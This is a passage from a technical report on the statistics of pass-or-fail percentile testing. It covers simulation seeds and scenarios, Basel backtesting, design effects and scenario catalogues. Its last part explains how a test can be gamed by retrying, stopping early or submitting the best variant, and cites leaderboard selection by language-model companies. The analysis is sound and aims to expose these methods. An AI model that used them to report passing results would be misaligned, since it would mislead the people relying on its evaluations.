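To keep the risk of passing an unsafe system low, a test must allow far fewer failures than the limit multiplied by the number of runs. With a limit of 0.25% and 2,000 runs, that product is 5. Hanson and Beard calculate that a plan allowing 5 failures passes a system exactly at the limit about 62% of the time. The plan passes a system with a failure rate of 0.26% in 58% of tests, and one with a rate of 0.28% in about half. To limit the consumer's risk, the chance of passing a system at the limit, to 10% or less, the engineer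 could allow only one failure, because allowing two gives 12.4% (computed).

NASA's *Statistical Sampling Plan Calculators* announces spreadsheets that use the minimum reliability and the highest acceptable probability of passing a non-compliant design to calculate the number of runs needed. Both figures come from the requirement, so if it gives only a percentile, the second input is missing.

### Good systems that fail

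Suppose a controller breaks the 50-second limit in 2% of runs, less than half the rate the city permits. It passes the 59-run test only 30% of the time (0.98^59), so the producer's risk for this controller is 70%. It passes the 124-run plan, which allows two exceedances, 55% of the time (0.082 + 0.207 + 0.259), which still leaves a producer's risk of 45%.

To have a 90% chance of passing the 59-run test, a controller must break the limit in no more than 0.18% of runs (1 − 0.9^(1/59)), or about one in 560, whereas the city asked for one in 20. Hanson and Beard do the same calculation for the plan of 1,705 runs with no failures, which has a required success rate of 99.865%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a vehicle needs a true success rate of about 99.994%, which means it fails less than one-twentieth as often as the requirement allows.

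The harshness also shows in the values such tests produce, which on average exceed the true percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) measured this excess for a bell curve in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. On average, the largest of 59 values lies 41% further from the mean than the true 95th percentile does. The excess is 24% for the third largest of 124 values and 21% for the fourth largest of 153. If the city's delays followed a bell curve with a mean of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 10, the true 95th percentile would be 46.4 seconds, comfortably within the limit. But the largest of 59 delays would average 53.1 seconds, the third largest of 124 would average 50.3, and the fourth largest of 153 would average 49.9.

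Hallee and Metzroth recommend 153 runs for their laboratory's safety analyses because further runs bring diminishing returns. Whether that number suits a developer depends on how good the system is. The 153-run plan allows three exceedances, and the controller with 2% exceedances would pass it 63% of the time (computed). That is twice its chance with 59 runs, but the controller would still fail more than one test in three.

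The developer and the city can look for the smallest plan that keeps both their risks within bounds. Suppose the city wants 5% consumer's risk at an exceedance probability of 5%, and the developer wants 10% producer's risk at 2%. They can check the 95/95 plans in order, starting with the one that allows no exceedances, until they find one that passes the 2% controller at least 90% of the time. With 286 runs and eight exceedances allowed, the chance of passing is 87.7%. With 311 runs and nine allowed, it is 90.2%. The developer therefore needs 311 runs, more than five times the minimum of 59.

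In Hanson and Beard's example of such a two-sided plan, the consumer's limit is a failure rate of 0.25%, the producer's is 0.125%, and both risks are 10%. The smallest plan that meets these goals allows 13 failures in 7,579 runs. Meeting the consumer's condition alone would take only 920 runs with no failures (0.9975^920 = 0.09997), but a product with a failure rate of 0.125% would pass that test only 32% of the time (0.99875^920). The other 6,659 runs are needed almost entirely to keep good products from being rejected.

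The closer the producer's rate is to the limit, the more runs it takes to tell the two apart. Hanson and Beard consider a system with a true failure rate of 0.20%, tested against a limit of 0.27% with 10% consumer's risk. A plan with 2,000 runs fails this system about 75% of the time, one with 20,000 runs about 25% of the time, and one with 200,000 runs almost never. A developer who cannot afford that many runs can still pass reliably by building a system with a lower failure rate, but this may cost more than the runs.

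### Repeating the same test

When a good system fails the test so often, two honest tests of it can easily disagree. If the developer and the city each make 59 independent runs of the controller with 2% exceedances, they will reach different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.304 × 0.696).

In *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, Pál and Makai (2013) examined this lack of repeatability, again by drawing values from a skewed distribution instead of running a reactor simulation. The largest of the 59 values in their first test was about 45. They repeated the test 1,000 times, and the maximum ranged from 22 to 132, exceeding 45 in 234 cases. An engineer who ran only one test might therefore have reported 25, 45 or 100 for the same reactor.

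Before anyone has seen the results, the second of two such tests is as likely to give the higher maximum as the lower one. Pál and Makai worry that when a regulator repeats an operator's analysis, half the time it will find a smaller safety margin than the operator reported, even if neither has made a mistake. They complain that analysts routinely forget that the maximum varies from test to test, and treat the reported value as a property of the reactor.

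One proposal is to count how many runs stay within a fixed limit instead of reporting a maximum. This removes a number that varies from test to test, but the verdict is no more repeatable, because when no exceedances are allowed, both methods pass and fail the same tests. A good controller passes more consistently only if the test plan includes more runs and allows some exceedances.

Pál and Makai also imagine a device with 2,500 possible states, of which 25 (1%) violate a safety limit. They tested it 100 times, drawing 59 states at random each time. In 55 of the 100 tests, none of the drawn states violated the limit, close to the 55.3% given by the formula (0.99^59). The number of tests that missed every violation fell to 45 out of 100 with 90 states per test, and to 1 out of 100 with 458.

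They count the 55 clean tests as false conclusions that the device is safe. That is correct if no state may violate the limit. Under a 95th-percentile requirement like the city's, though, a device with 1% violations complies, so the 55 passes are correct and the other 45 tests give the wrong verdict. The most severe violation in the experiment occurs in a single state, and only 5 of the 100 tests with 59 states found it. A regulator who worries about that state should set a stricter percentile, since even a perfectly reliable 95th-percentile test would pass the device.

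### Who is among those that pass

A city that buys controllers sees only which ones passed. The number of non-compliant controllers among them depends on the mix that developers submit, as in the earlier example of 1,000 controllers, and on the length of the test. Suppose developers submit 100 controllers, half with a 10% exceedance rate and half with a 2% rate.

With 10 runs and no exceedances allowed, an average of 17.4 of the 50 non-compliant systems pass (50 × 0.9^10), along with 40.9 of the 50 good ones (50 × 0.98^10). Non-compliant systems therefore make up 30% of the 58.3 that pass. The same calculation gives these averages for longer plans.

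| Test plan | Non-compliant systems that pass | Good systems that pass | Non-compliant share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs, no exceedances | 17.4 | 40.9 | 30% |
| 59 runs, no exceedances | 0.1 | 15.2 | 0.7% |
| 124 runs, at most two | 0.01 | 27.4 | 0.04% |
| 311 runs, at most nine | under 0.01 | 45.1 | under 0.01% |

Increasing the test from 10 runs to 59 rejects almost all the non-compliant systems, but it also rejects 35 of the 50 good ones. The longer plans pass the good systems that the 59-run test rejects, without passing more of the non-compliant ones.

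These shares would be higher if the non-compliant systems in the example were closer to the limit. If they exceeded it in 6% of runs instead of 10%, the 59-run test would pass 1.3 of them on average (50 × 0.94^59), and they would make up 8% of the passes. The 311-run plan would reduce that share to about 1%.

Under the 59-run plan, an average of 84.7 of the 100 systems fail, and 34.8 of those, or 41%, are good. A developer whose controller failed because of one delay of 53 seconds can therefore reasonably say that it may have been bad luck. The computing time for another 59 runs with new seeds may also cost far less than a redesign. The controller with 2% exceedances has the same 30% chance of passing the second test as it had of passing the first.

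This is why even honest developers are tempted to retry a harsh test. But the developer of a non-compliant controller can make the same argument, and a pass obtained after repeated attempts no longer carries 95% confidence. Hanson and Beard do recommend running some cases with different random numbers, or with more runs, but their purpose is to find out how much of the design is there only to satisfy the statistics, not to replace a failed verdict with a later pass.

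### Banks and the 250-day test

Banking supervisors have used a short test of a percentile claim since the 1990s. A bank that uses its own model to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses has to calculate a daily *value-at-risk*, an amount that its loss should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the supervisor counts how many of the past 250 trading days were exceptions, meaning days when the loss exceeded that amount. The arithmetic is the same as for the traffic controller, with days in place of runs.

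An accurate model has 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average. A model with four or fewer is in the "green zone", where the supervisor has little reason for concern. But a model that has exceptions on 2% of days, twice the permitted share, still falls in the green zone 43.9% of the time, according to the error table in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. A model that has exceptions on 3% of days falls there 12.8% of the time.

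The difference between covering 99% and 97% of days matters to a bank's safety. If trading results follow a bell curve, the 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations from the mean and the 97th lies 1.88. The Basel Committee points out that the correct risk figure is therefore nearly 25% larger than the figure from a model that covers only 97% of days.

A stricter cut-off would catch more of these models, but it would also reject more accurate ones. The green zone ends at four exceptions, and an accurate model exceeds that 10.8% of the time. If a single exception meant rejection, 91.9% of accurate models would fail. The committee found no cut-off that keeps both errors low, so it rejected a single threshold. Models with five to nine exceptions fall in an amber zone (yellow in 1996), and those with ten or more fall in a red zone.

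In the amber zone the bank must hold more capital, and the amount rises with each exception. Under the Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach*, the multiplier applied to the bank's risk figure is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 in the red zone. The committee chose the steps so that the extra capital roughly makes up for the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. For a bell curve, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, which is close to the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70, a factor of about 1.13.

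The city's plan treats a controller as non-compliant until the runs show otherwise, whereas under the Basel zones the supervisor acts only on evidence against the model, because the amber zone begins at a number of exceptions that an accurate model would rarely reach. The committee could hardly have required proof of accuracy from 250 days, since a claim about the 99th percentile with 95% confidence needs at least 299 observations. Even a model with exceptions on exactly 1% of days has an 8.1% chance of completing 250 days without any, which is above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. If the green zone were used as an acceptance test, its consumer's risk would be 89%, because a model just over the limit has that chance of at most four exceptions.

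Bank supervisors can tolerate this better than a city that approves a controller once, because they keep testing. Under the 1996 framework, they count the exceptions from the latest twelve months every quarter. If separate years are independent, a model with twice the permitted exceptions has a 92% chance of leaving the green zone in at least one of three years (1 − 0.439^3). An accurate model has a 29% chance of doing so, which is one reason the first consequence is a higher capital charge and a bank loses the use of its model only in serious cases. A bank also cannot retry, since it has only one record of past trading days. It can argue that its exceptions were bad luck, but in 1996 the committee put the burden of proof in the yellow zone on the bank.

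The cut-off for individual trading desks is more lenient. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99th percentile in twelve months. According to the committee's error table, a desk with exceptions on 5% of days, five times the permitted share, stays within that limit 52% of the time. Some of the desks that pass this test may fail a second one, which allows at most 30 exceptions at the 97.5th percentile.

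All these probabilities assume that exceptions on different days are independent. The Basel Committee calls this the main assumption of its test and describes when it fails. If markets suddenly become more volatile, a bank can have ten exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason. The supervisor may then respond differently than it would to ten separate incidents.

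## Can more seeds make up for too few scenarios?

Runs of a simulator can share a cause, just as a bank's exceptions can. Two runs of the same emergency call have the same address, hour and weather, so if one is slow, the other is likely to be slow too. A new seed needs only computing time, while a new scenario needs traffic counts, call records or a modeller's work. A developer may therefore be tempted to run a few scenarios with many seeds and report the total number of runs.

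### Ten scenarios with 100 seeds each

Suppose one in ten of the city's scenarios is bad for the controller, perhaps because the route crosses a railway. The delay exceeds 50 seconds in half the runs of a bad scenario and never does in the other scenarios. The exceedance probability over all runs is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, which is exactly the limit.

The developer draws ten scenarios at random and runs each with 100 seeds. If the draw includes a bad scenario, 100 seeds will almost certainly reveal it. But there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that the draw contains no bad scenario, in which case all 1,000 runs stay within the limit. If each of the 1,000 runs had its own scenario and seed, the chance of no exceedance would be 0.95^1000, less than one in 10^22. The 1,000 runs from ten scenarios reveal an exceedance about as often as 20 independent runs would, and a million seeds per scenario would do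 no better.

The controller passes a 59-run test only 4.8% of the time when each run uses a new scenario and a new seed. The 59-run formula applies because the runs are independent and each has a 5% chance of an exceedance, regardless of how much of that chance comes from the scenario and how much from the seed.

Extra seeds help somewhat. With *s* seeds per scenario, the probability that a random scenario shows no exceedance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5^*s*. These are the resulting minimum plans for catching this particular controller 95% of the time (computed).

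| Seeds per scenario | Fewest scenarios | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 39 | 78 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 100 | 29 | 2,900 |

The saving in scenarios depends on the bad scenarios exceeding the limit in only half their runs. Another controller might exceed it in every run of 5% of the scenarios and never in the rest. For that controller, one seed per scenario is as informative as a thousand, and the test needs 59 scenarios however many seeds it uses. The developer doesn't know in advance which kind of controller is being tested, so a guarantee has to cover both. A plan that uses ten scenarios and allows no exceedances therefore has a consumer's risk of 60% (0.95^10), the same as a plan with ten runs.

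### Three claims that sound alike

"95% within 50 seconds" could mean three different things. So far the city has asked for the *pooled claim*, that at most 5% of runs exceed the limit when both scenario and seed vary. To support this claim, the developer draws a new scenario and a new seed for every run.

The *listed-scenario claim* is that the controller meets the 95th-percentile limit within each scenario on a fixed list, such as ten addresses that the city names in advance. The list is the whole population of scenarios, and only the seeds are random. Each scenario needs its own 59 runs, so ten scenarios need 590. If the controller has to pass in every scenario, a longer list doesn't raise the consumer's risk, because a controller that is non-compliant in even one scenario fails the test at least 95% of the time. But a longer list does make good controllers more likely to fail. A controller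 that exceeds the limit in 1% of runs in every scenario passes all ten only 0.3% of the time (0.99^590).

If the city instead issues a separate certificate for each address, a controller just over the limit at all ten has a 39% chance of earning at least one false certificate (1 − 0.9515^10). Reducing that chance to 5% takes 103 seeds per address.

The *most-scenarios claim* is that at least 95% of all scenarios each meet their own 95th-percentile limit. A controller can satisfy either this claim or the pooled claim without satisfying the other. The controller with the railway problem just meets the pooled limit, but it fails the most-scenarios claim because 10% of its scenarios exceed their own limits. Another controller could exceed 50 seconds in every run of 5% of scenarios and in 5% of runs of the other scenarios. It would satisfy the most-scenarios claim but fail the pooled claim, because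 its pooled exceedance probability would be 9.75%, above the 5% allowed.

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) makes a similar distinction in medical statistics, between predicting a measurement on a new patient and predicting another measurement on a patient already in the data. For a new patient, one of the paper's methods draws a single measurement at random from each existing patient, which makes the values independent. This method needs at least 39 patients to give a two-sided 95% prediction range, however many measurements each patient has.

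A developer who has already run 59 scenarios with 100 seeds each could likewise pick one run per scenario at random and apply the 59-run rule. This ignores the other 5,841 runs, and if some scenarios have exceedances, the verdict may depend on which runs are picked. Dunn and colleagues note the same weakness in their method and also offer a version that averages over many random draws. That version guarantees only 90% for a nominal 95%, though they find that it usually achieves close to 95%.

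### The effective number of runs

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost by repeating scenarios instead of running new ones. It uses the *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), which is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario and also the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios. If ρ is 0, runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and if ρ is 1, every seed gives the same result for a given scenario.

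If *s* runs are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance *s*σ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the *s*(*s* − 1) ordered pairs of runs. Dividing the new variance by the old one gives the *design effect*:

1 + (*s* − 1)ρ

The *effective number of runs* is the actual number divided by the design effect. With ten scenarios, 100 seeds each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 1,000 runs count as about 33 independent runs. With only ten seeds per scenario, the 100 runs would count as about 27. As the number of seeds grows, each scenario's contribution approaches 1/ρ, so ten scenarios can never count as more than 33.3 independent runs when ρ = 0.3.

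The same problem arises when researchers give a language model the same prompt repeatedly. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, has about 20 observations per prompt and measures an intraclass correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 observations count as 407 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the formula to programming tasks with several repeats each. The tasks correspond to the city's scenarios and the repeats to its seeds. In reading tests, several questions may be about the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that adjust for such groups, and notes that a group with perfectly correlated scores counts as a single observation.

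The effective number is only an approximation when the claim concerns a percentile, because the formula describes the variance of an average. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) points out that a design effect is specific to a particular statistic, and finds that the design effect for a common rank-based test does not reduce to a simple factor.

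Putting the effective number into the binomial formula estimates the chance of passing well in the railway example, but the estimate can be much too low in other cases. In the railway example, the variance between scenarios is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225 and the total variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so ρ is 0.47. The 1,000 runs count as 21 independent runs, which gives a 34% chance of passing (0.95^21), close to the true 35%. Suppose instead that a controller exceeds the limit in 10% of runs in half the scenarios and never in the other half, and the developer tests three scenarios with 1,000 seeds each. Then ρ is 0.053 and the effective number is 56, which gives a 5.7% chance of passing. The true chance is 12.5% (0.5^3), because the controller passes whenever all three scenarios come from the half where it never exceeds the limit.

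The developer also has to estimate ρ. The developer can't do this from a test without exceedances, because the pass-or-fail results are all the same. The developer could calculate ρ from the delays in seconds, but if the draw missed the bad scenarios, the result describes only the good ones. Even when the data allow an estimate, a small number of groups adds uncertainty. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated studies with several texts from each person. The usual formulas gave accurate confidence intervals only with corrections to both the effective number of texts and the degrees of freedom.

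Counting scenarios and using the exact formula is therefore safer for a pass-or-fail verdict. The effective number is more useful for planning, or for showing that a large total is really a small test. Kaur (2026) takes a similar precaution in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counting only approximately independent trials towards the number of prompts that a safety test of an AI model needs.

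### Seeds reused across scenarios

Runs of different scenarios can also be correlated. A test script might use seeds 1 to 10 in every scenario. Suppose 5% of seeds produce a breakdown that blocks the main junction and delays every emergency vehicle in the city, and nothing else causes an exceedance. A test of 59 scenarios with these ten seeds has 590 runs, but this controller would pass it 60% of the time (0.95^10). With a single seed for all 59 scenarios, the controller would pass 95% of the time.

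In a real simulator the effect is usually weaker. Once the traffic differs between two scenarios, the program may use the same random numbers for different events, so seed 7 won't necessarily cause a breakdown in both. But the developer can't tell how much correlation remains without measuring it. Using a new seed for every run makes that measurement unnecessary and takes no extra computation.

Reusing seeds does help when comparing two controllers. If both run the same scenarios with the same seeds, less of the difference between their results is due to chance. The model comparisons in *Who Gets Named* benefit in the same way because the models answer the same prompts. The paper warns that applying the usual design effect to these comparisons would adjust the uncertainty in the wrong direction.

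### How many runs the most-scenarios claim needs

To check the most-scenarios claim, the developer could draw scenarios at random, run each with 59 seeds and require that no run exceed the limit. If the test caught every bad scenario, 59 scenarios would be enough. But a scenario in which just over 5% of runs exceed the limit still passes all 59 seeds about 4.85% of the time, and the plan has to allow for this.

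The hardest controller to catch has just over 5% bad scenarios, each just over its limit, and no exceedances elsewhere. A random scenario then appears clean with a probability of

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.0485 = 0.9524

95% confidence requires 0.9524^*n* to be at most 5%. This value is 5.1% for 61 scenarios and 4.9% for 62, so the test needs 62 scenarios with 59 seeds each, or 3,658 runs.

Spreading the runs over more scenarios reduces the number of runs needed. If more than 5% of scenarios each exceed the limit in more than 5% of runs, then more than 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of all runs exceed it. The developer can rule that out with 95% confidence if 1,197 runs, each with its own scenario and seed, all stay within the limit (0.9975^1197 = 0.04997). This plan needs a third of the runs but 19 times as many scenarios. Which plan takes less work depends on whether a random generator produces the scenarios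 or people spend weeks modelling them.

If the controller fails, the plan with 59 seeds per scenario also gives the engineers a much better idea of which scenarios cause the trouble. Both plans often reject good controllers. A controller that exceeds the limit in 0.1% of runs in every scenario passes the 1,197-run plan 30% of the time and the 3,658-run plan 3% of the time.

### NASA's heavy and light rockets

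Rocket engineers have a practical reason to separate the two kinds of variation. An engine's thrust and a component's weight are uncertain during design but fixed once the vehicle is on the launch pad, while gusts vary from flight to flight. Statisticians call uncertainty about a fixed value *epistemic* and random variation *aleatory*. In this report's terms, the assembled vehicle is part of the scenario, and the seed determines the chance events of the flight.

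Hanson and Beard simulate "sluggish" (heavy and slow) and "sporty" (light and fast) vehicles separately, because the pooled success rate can meet a requirement that one type fails. Suppose the requirement allows failure in 0.135% of flights, and that one vehicle in ten is sluggish and fails 1% of the time, while the others fail 0.03% of the time. The pooled failure rate is 0.127%, which meets the requirement, but the sluggish vehicles fail about seven times as often as it allows.

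For Ares I, a NASA launch vehicle, the engineers therefore built several vehicle models. Besides the heavy and the light one, they had a hybrid with a slow first stage and a fast upper stage, a model that ends the flight with little oxygen left, and another that ends it with little hydrogen left. To build such a model, they chose how extreme a result should be, for instance how low the payload capacity, and searched for the most probable combination of weights, thrust and drag that produces it. They then planned a trajectory for that vehicle and ran the Monte Carlo simulation with only the uncertainties that remain on the day of the flight.

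This gives three percentages instead of one. The choice of vehicle model sets the share of assembled vehicles the design covers, and the choice of wind and temperature sets the share of days on which they can fly. The simulation gives the share of those flights that reach orbit. Hanson and Beard expect the last percentage to be the highest, because engineers can choose not to launch a weak vehicle or fly on a bad day, but they can't call back a rocket after launch.

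Testing a few extreme vehicles takes far fewer runs than testing 62 random ones, but the engineers have to know which vehicles are extreme. They know this for payload, because a heavier vehicle carries less. Flight control responds much less regularly to properties such as fuel slosh. Hanson and Beard therefore leave most of those properties in the random draw, which also keeps the number of simulations manageable. They also advise varying those properties one at a time. Their statistics assume that vehicles are assembled at random, so the percentages would not hold if someone picked components to obtain a particular kind of vehicle.

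### Scenario catalogues and their weights

Many developers have only a catalogue of scenarios that experts put together, not a population to draw from. A catalogue suits the listed-scenario claim, but for the pooled claim the developer also has to know how often each kind of scenario occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for automated vehicles that multiplies each category's failure probability by its share of real driving, then adds the results to get the overall failure probability.

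The share of real calls that each scenario represents can change whether the controller passes. Suppose the city's catalogue has ten scenarios, and the controller exceeds 50 seconds in 20% of runs of one scenario, a rush-hour trip over the only bridge, and in 1% of runs of each of the other nine. Running all ten equally often gives an average of 2.9%, which appears to meet the requirement. But if 30% of real emergency calls involve the bridge trip, the correct figure is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%.

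The simplest remedy is to draw each run's scenario from the catalogue with probability equal to its real-world share. Fifty-nine such runs without an exceedance support the pooled claim for the catalogue, regardless of the catalogue's size. Calls unlike anything in the catalogue remain untested.

A developer could instead run every scenario 59 times and apply the weights afterwards. If none of the 590 runs exceeds the limit, the worst case is a controller whose exceedances all happen on the bridge. The 59 bridge runs show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of bridge trips exceed the limit, so at most 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% of all trips in the city do. Drawing the scenarios by weight would have given the same bound with 200 runs.

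A standard rule from the survey statistician Leslie Kish divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Under this rule, these 590 runs would count as about 408, twice the number that the worst case supports. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) roughly splits the total design effect into one factor for unequal weights and another for clustering, but describes the split as illustrative. The split assumes that the weights are unrelated to the rest of the design, but the health surveys in that study deliberately sample some groups more heavily. People who compile test catalogues do the same when they add difficult cases.

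The weights also go out of date. Zhao and colleagues write that changes such as new roads and roadworks affect how often a vehicle meets each scenario, and they consider keeping up with these changes an open problem.

Scenarios chosen to cover the range of conditions evenly are not independent random draws, so the binomial formula doesn't apply to them. *Methods for Optimizing a Monte Carlo Campaign for an Aerospace Model* (Larocca, Uccella and colleagues, 2024) varies 15 uncertain inputs of a rocket model using a Sobol sequence, which spaces points more evenly than random sampling would. It stops at 63 runs because the average has settled. That is more than the 59 independent runs needed for a 95/95 claim, but these runs don't support one.

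A good catalogue may still find faults that random scenarios miss. Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches on a fault that occurs in only one category of scenario, and find that neither is always better. Suppose a developer has 100 runs and ten categories, and the fault occurs in a tenth of its category's cases. Ten runs per category find it 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). 100 random runs find it 1% of the time if the category makes up 0.1% of real driving, and 99% of the time if it makes up half. A fault that only the catalogue finds may be so rare in real driving that fixing it hardly changes the overall failure rate.

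### Catalogue and random traffic in one driving test

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an assessment of automated driving that uses both methods and keeps their results separate. One part tests a catalogue of basic skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and the other tests driving in random traffic. For each skill, the cases cover the range of speeds and distances, with more where a crash is harder to avoid. The assessment leaves out cases that are trivial or in which no driver could avoid a crash.

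The method attaches a non-binomial confidence level to each skill that the car passes. Liu and colleagues assume that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they narrow the range of similar cases as the risk rises. The confidence level therefore depends on how smoothly the software's behavior changes from case to case. An abrupt fault between two tested cases would violate the assumption.

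The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies the method in simulation to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The catalogue has 783 cases across 14 skills, with 33 to 99 cases per skill, and each case is run three times. The system fails a skill if it has a single collision, and it passed six of the 14. One of the six was responding to cut-ins, which had 36 cases. If those had been random draws, passing them all would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 8% of such cases lead to a collision (1 − 0.05^(1/36)).

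The three repeats give little information about chance within a case, because a case that ends in a collision 5% of the time gets through three runs without one 86% of the time. But the published collision rates give some indication of how much the repeats differ. The rate for unprotected left turns corresponds to 7 collisions in 273 runs, and the rate for merging into a roundabout to 8 in 120 (computed). Neither 7 nor 8 is divisible by three, so for each skill at least one case must have ended in a collision in some repeats but not others. The same is true of one other failed skill. For the remaining five, the number of collisions is a multiple of three, as it would be if every repeat of a case ended the same way, in which case more seeds would have added nothing.

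For the random-traffic test, Liu and colleagues simulated about 3,500 laps of a route through a test site in Michigan, with new surrounding traffic on every lap. The simulation makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. After correcting for this, the team estimates about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The car also got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when another car entered at a particular relative position. Liu and colleagues doubt that a catalogue would have found this fault.

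However, all 3,500 laps follow the same route with different traffic, so they can't show how much the crash rate would differ in another town.

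## How can a developer exploit a test that is too short?

Suppose 20 developers each submit a controller that breaks the 50-second limit in 10% of runs, and the city gives each of them one 10-run test with no exceedances allowed. Each controller has a 35% chance of passing, so about seven of the 20 pass. Nobody has cheated, and the seven developers may believe their controllers comply. If each test had 59 runs, there would be a 96% chance that all 20 controllers would fail (0.998^20).

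A single developer who takes the 10-run test 20 times also gets about seven passes and needs to show the city only one.

### Repeating the test with new seeds

Let *a* be the chance that a controller passes one test. If each attempt uses new scenarios and seeds, the controller fails *m* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *a*)^*m*. Its chance of passing at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*

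The controller with 10% exceedances has an 88% chance (1 − 0.651^5) of passing the 10-run test at least once in five attempts. The five attempts take 50 runs, fewer than one 59-run test, and contain five exceedances on average. But if the developer submits only the successful attempt, the city sees ten runs without an exceedance.

The table gives the chance of at least one pass, computed from the formula. Neither test allows an exceedance.

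| Attempts | 10 runs, *p* = 10% | 59 runs, *p* = 10% | 59 runs, *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 5 | 88% | 1.0% | 22% |
| 14 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 50% |

A longer test protects the city well against a controller that is far over the limit. The 10% controller needs about 500 attempts on average to pass the 59-run test (1/0.9^59). The protection is much weaker against a controller just over the limit, which passes any 95/95 plan nearly 5% of the time. Even with the 311-run plan, fourteen attempts give it about an even chance of passing at least once. With the 10% consumer's risk that NASA commonly accepts, seven attempts are enough (1 − 0.9^7 = 52%).

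A developer can also abandon each attempt at its first exceedance instead of completing all the runs, and so needs only to wait for enough clean runs in a row. For the controller with a 10% chance of exceedance per run, getting ten clean runs in a row takes 19 runs on average, from the formula (1/0.9^10 − 1)/0.1. Getting 59 in a row takes about 5,000.

Repeating the test works just as well when the developer reports a tolerance limit in seconds instead of a pass. When Pál and Makai repeated their 59-run test 1,000 times, the maximum fell below the true 95th percentile in about 60 of the tests. An analyst who runs 14 such tests and reports only the lowest maximum will understate the 95th percentile about half the time.

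### Adding runs until the result is good

A developer who fails the 59-run test can keep the results and add more runs. Extending the test once, to 93 runs, raises the consumer's risk to about 7.5%, as calculated earlier, and the developer can keep extending it. The next 95/95 plans allow two exceedances in 124 runs, three in 153, four in 181 and five in 208. If the developer moves on to the next plan after each failure, a controller at the limit has a 9.3% chance of passing by 124 runs, 10.6% by 153, 11.7% by 181 and 12.6% by 208 (computed).

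The final report can be accurate in every detail. It might show five exceedances in 208 runs, and allowing five exceedances in 208 runs is a valid plan if it was chosen in advance. The 95% confidence is still false, because the developer would have stopped at 59, 93 or 124 runs if the results had been better there.

The damage is far greater if the developer uses no statistical margin and stops as soon as the observed share of exceedances is 5% or less. If the developer first checks after 20 runs, a controller just over the limit has a 74% chance of passing at that check, an 80% chance of passing by 40 runs, and an 86% chance by 80 runs. A controller with an exceedance probability of exactly 5% would be certain to pass eventually if the developer never gave up.

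The controller with 10% exceedances gains much less from this. It has a 39% chance of passing after 20 runs, and allowing unlimited further runs raises that to only about 45%. Its best chance of passing is early, because its observed share of exceedances settles near 10% as runs accumulate.

### Submitting the best of many variants

A developer can also test many versions of a controller once each. If all 20 versions break the limit in 10% of runs, at least one is almost certain to pass a 10-run test. The probability is the same as for 20 attempts with one controller, but the developer can justify the testing more easily because comparing designs is normal engineering.

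Sometimes one version really is better than the others. Suppose one of the 20 breaks the limit in 2% of runs and the other 19 in 10%. In a 10-run test, the good version passes 82% of the time, but an average of 6.6 bad versions pass too, so a developer who picks a passing version at random will probably pick a bad one. In a 59-run test, the good version passes only 30% of the time, but an average of just 0.04 bad versions pass, so a version that passes is very likely the good one.

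Companies that make language models have used this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt and compare the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates the effect of testing several variants privately and publishing only the best. It estimates ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which infers them from wins and losses. Testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. In another simulation, a company whose models were worse on average than a competitor's overtook it on the leaderboard because the competitor submitted only one model.

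This has also happened outside simulations. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports the study's finding that some companies privately tested many variants before a public release and published only the best performer.

If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 50 points therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 27 points. Five variants would give more than half the gain, since the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

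Some of the differences between variants may be real, and the rest come from which prompts and voters each variant happened to get. More votes per variant would reduce the effect of chance. The company would then publish a variant that Arena's users prefer, though it might not be the best for other purposes.

### Choosing seeds and scenarios after seeing the results

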